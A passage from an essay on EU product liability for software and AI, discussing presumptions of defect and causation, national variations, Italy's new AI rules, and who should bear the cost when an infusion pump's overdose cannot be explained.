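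National rules will differ on points that affect unexplained failures. Finland will not allow the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. Finland and Sweden have also dropped the requirement that a claimant's difficulties be "excessive", according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), and courts may have to decide whether the directive permits this. In Britain, the Law Commission proposed on 8 October 2026 that strict product liability cover software and AI, but this is not yet law.

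The European Union also planned a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it. Members of the European Parliament disagree about whether to bring such rules back, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Italy has already introduced its own rules. Since 30 September 2026, people harmed by an AI system there have been able to seek disclosure of evidence, benefit from a rebuttable presumption of causation, and claim directly against liability insurers, according to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*.

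### Makers who cannot know either

Manufacturers can reasonably object that they may know no more than the patient does. If nobody can find out why the pump gave an overdose, the presumptions could require its maker to disprove a defect it cannot investigate. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU’s New Product Liability Directive* reports that the European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has asked the European Commission to clarify how the presumptions work.

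This objection is weaker because the court is deciding who bears a loss of €40,000, not whom to blame. The maker can do more than the patient to prevent such losses or spread their cost. It can design the pump to keep its records when it restarts. If the records showed that the patient had entered the dose herself, the maker might rebut the presumption without explaining everything that happened inside the pump. It can also test more pumps and look for patterns in complaints. To spread the cost, it can insure itself or raise its prices. Ten overdoses costing €40,000 each among 100,000 pumps come to €4 a pump. The patient could buy insurance too, but that would give the maker no reason to improve its product.

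These measures won't always be enough. Testing cannot demonstrate the extremely low failure rates that people expect of the most critical machines, and insurers may struggle to price a failure that has never happened. Liability could also drive a useful product off the market, which would hurt patients if the pump prevented far more injuries than it caused. The directive allows member states to use compensation schemes when an injured person can't collect damages from anyone liable, but these schemes give makers less reason to be careful.

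A maker that cannot adequately record, test or insure against a machine's failures can still decline to sell it. Matthias thought giving up learning machines was unrealistic, and he may be right about them in general. But the pump's maker only has to decide whether to sell this pump, knowing how little it could find out about a failure.
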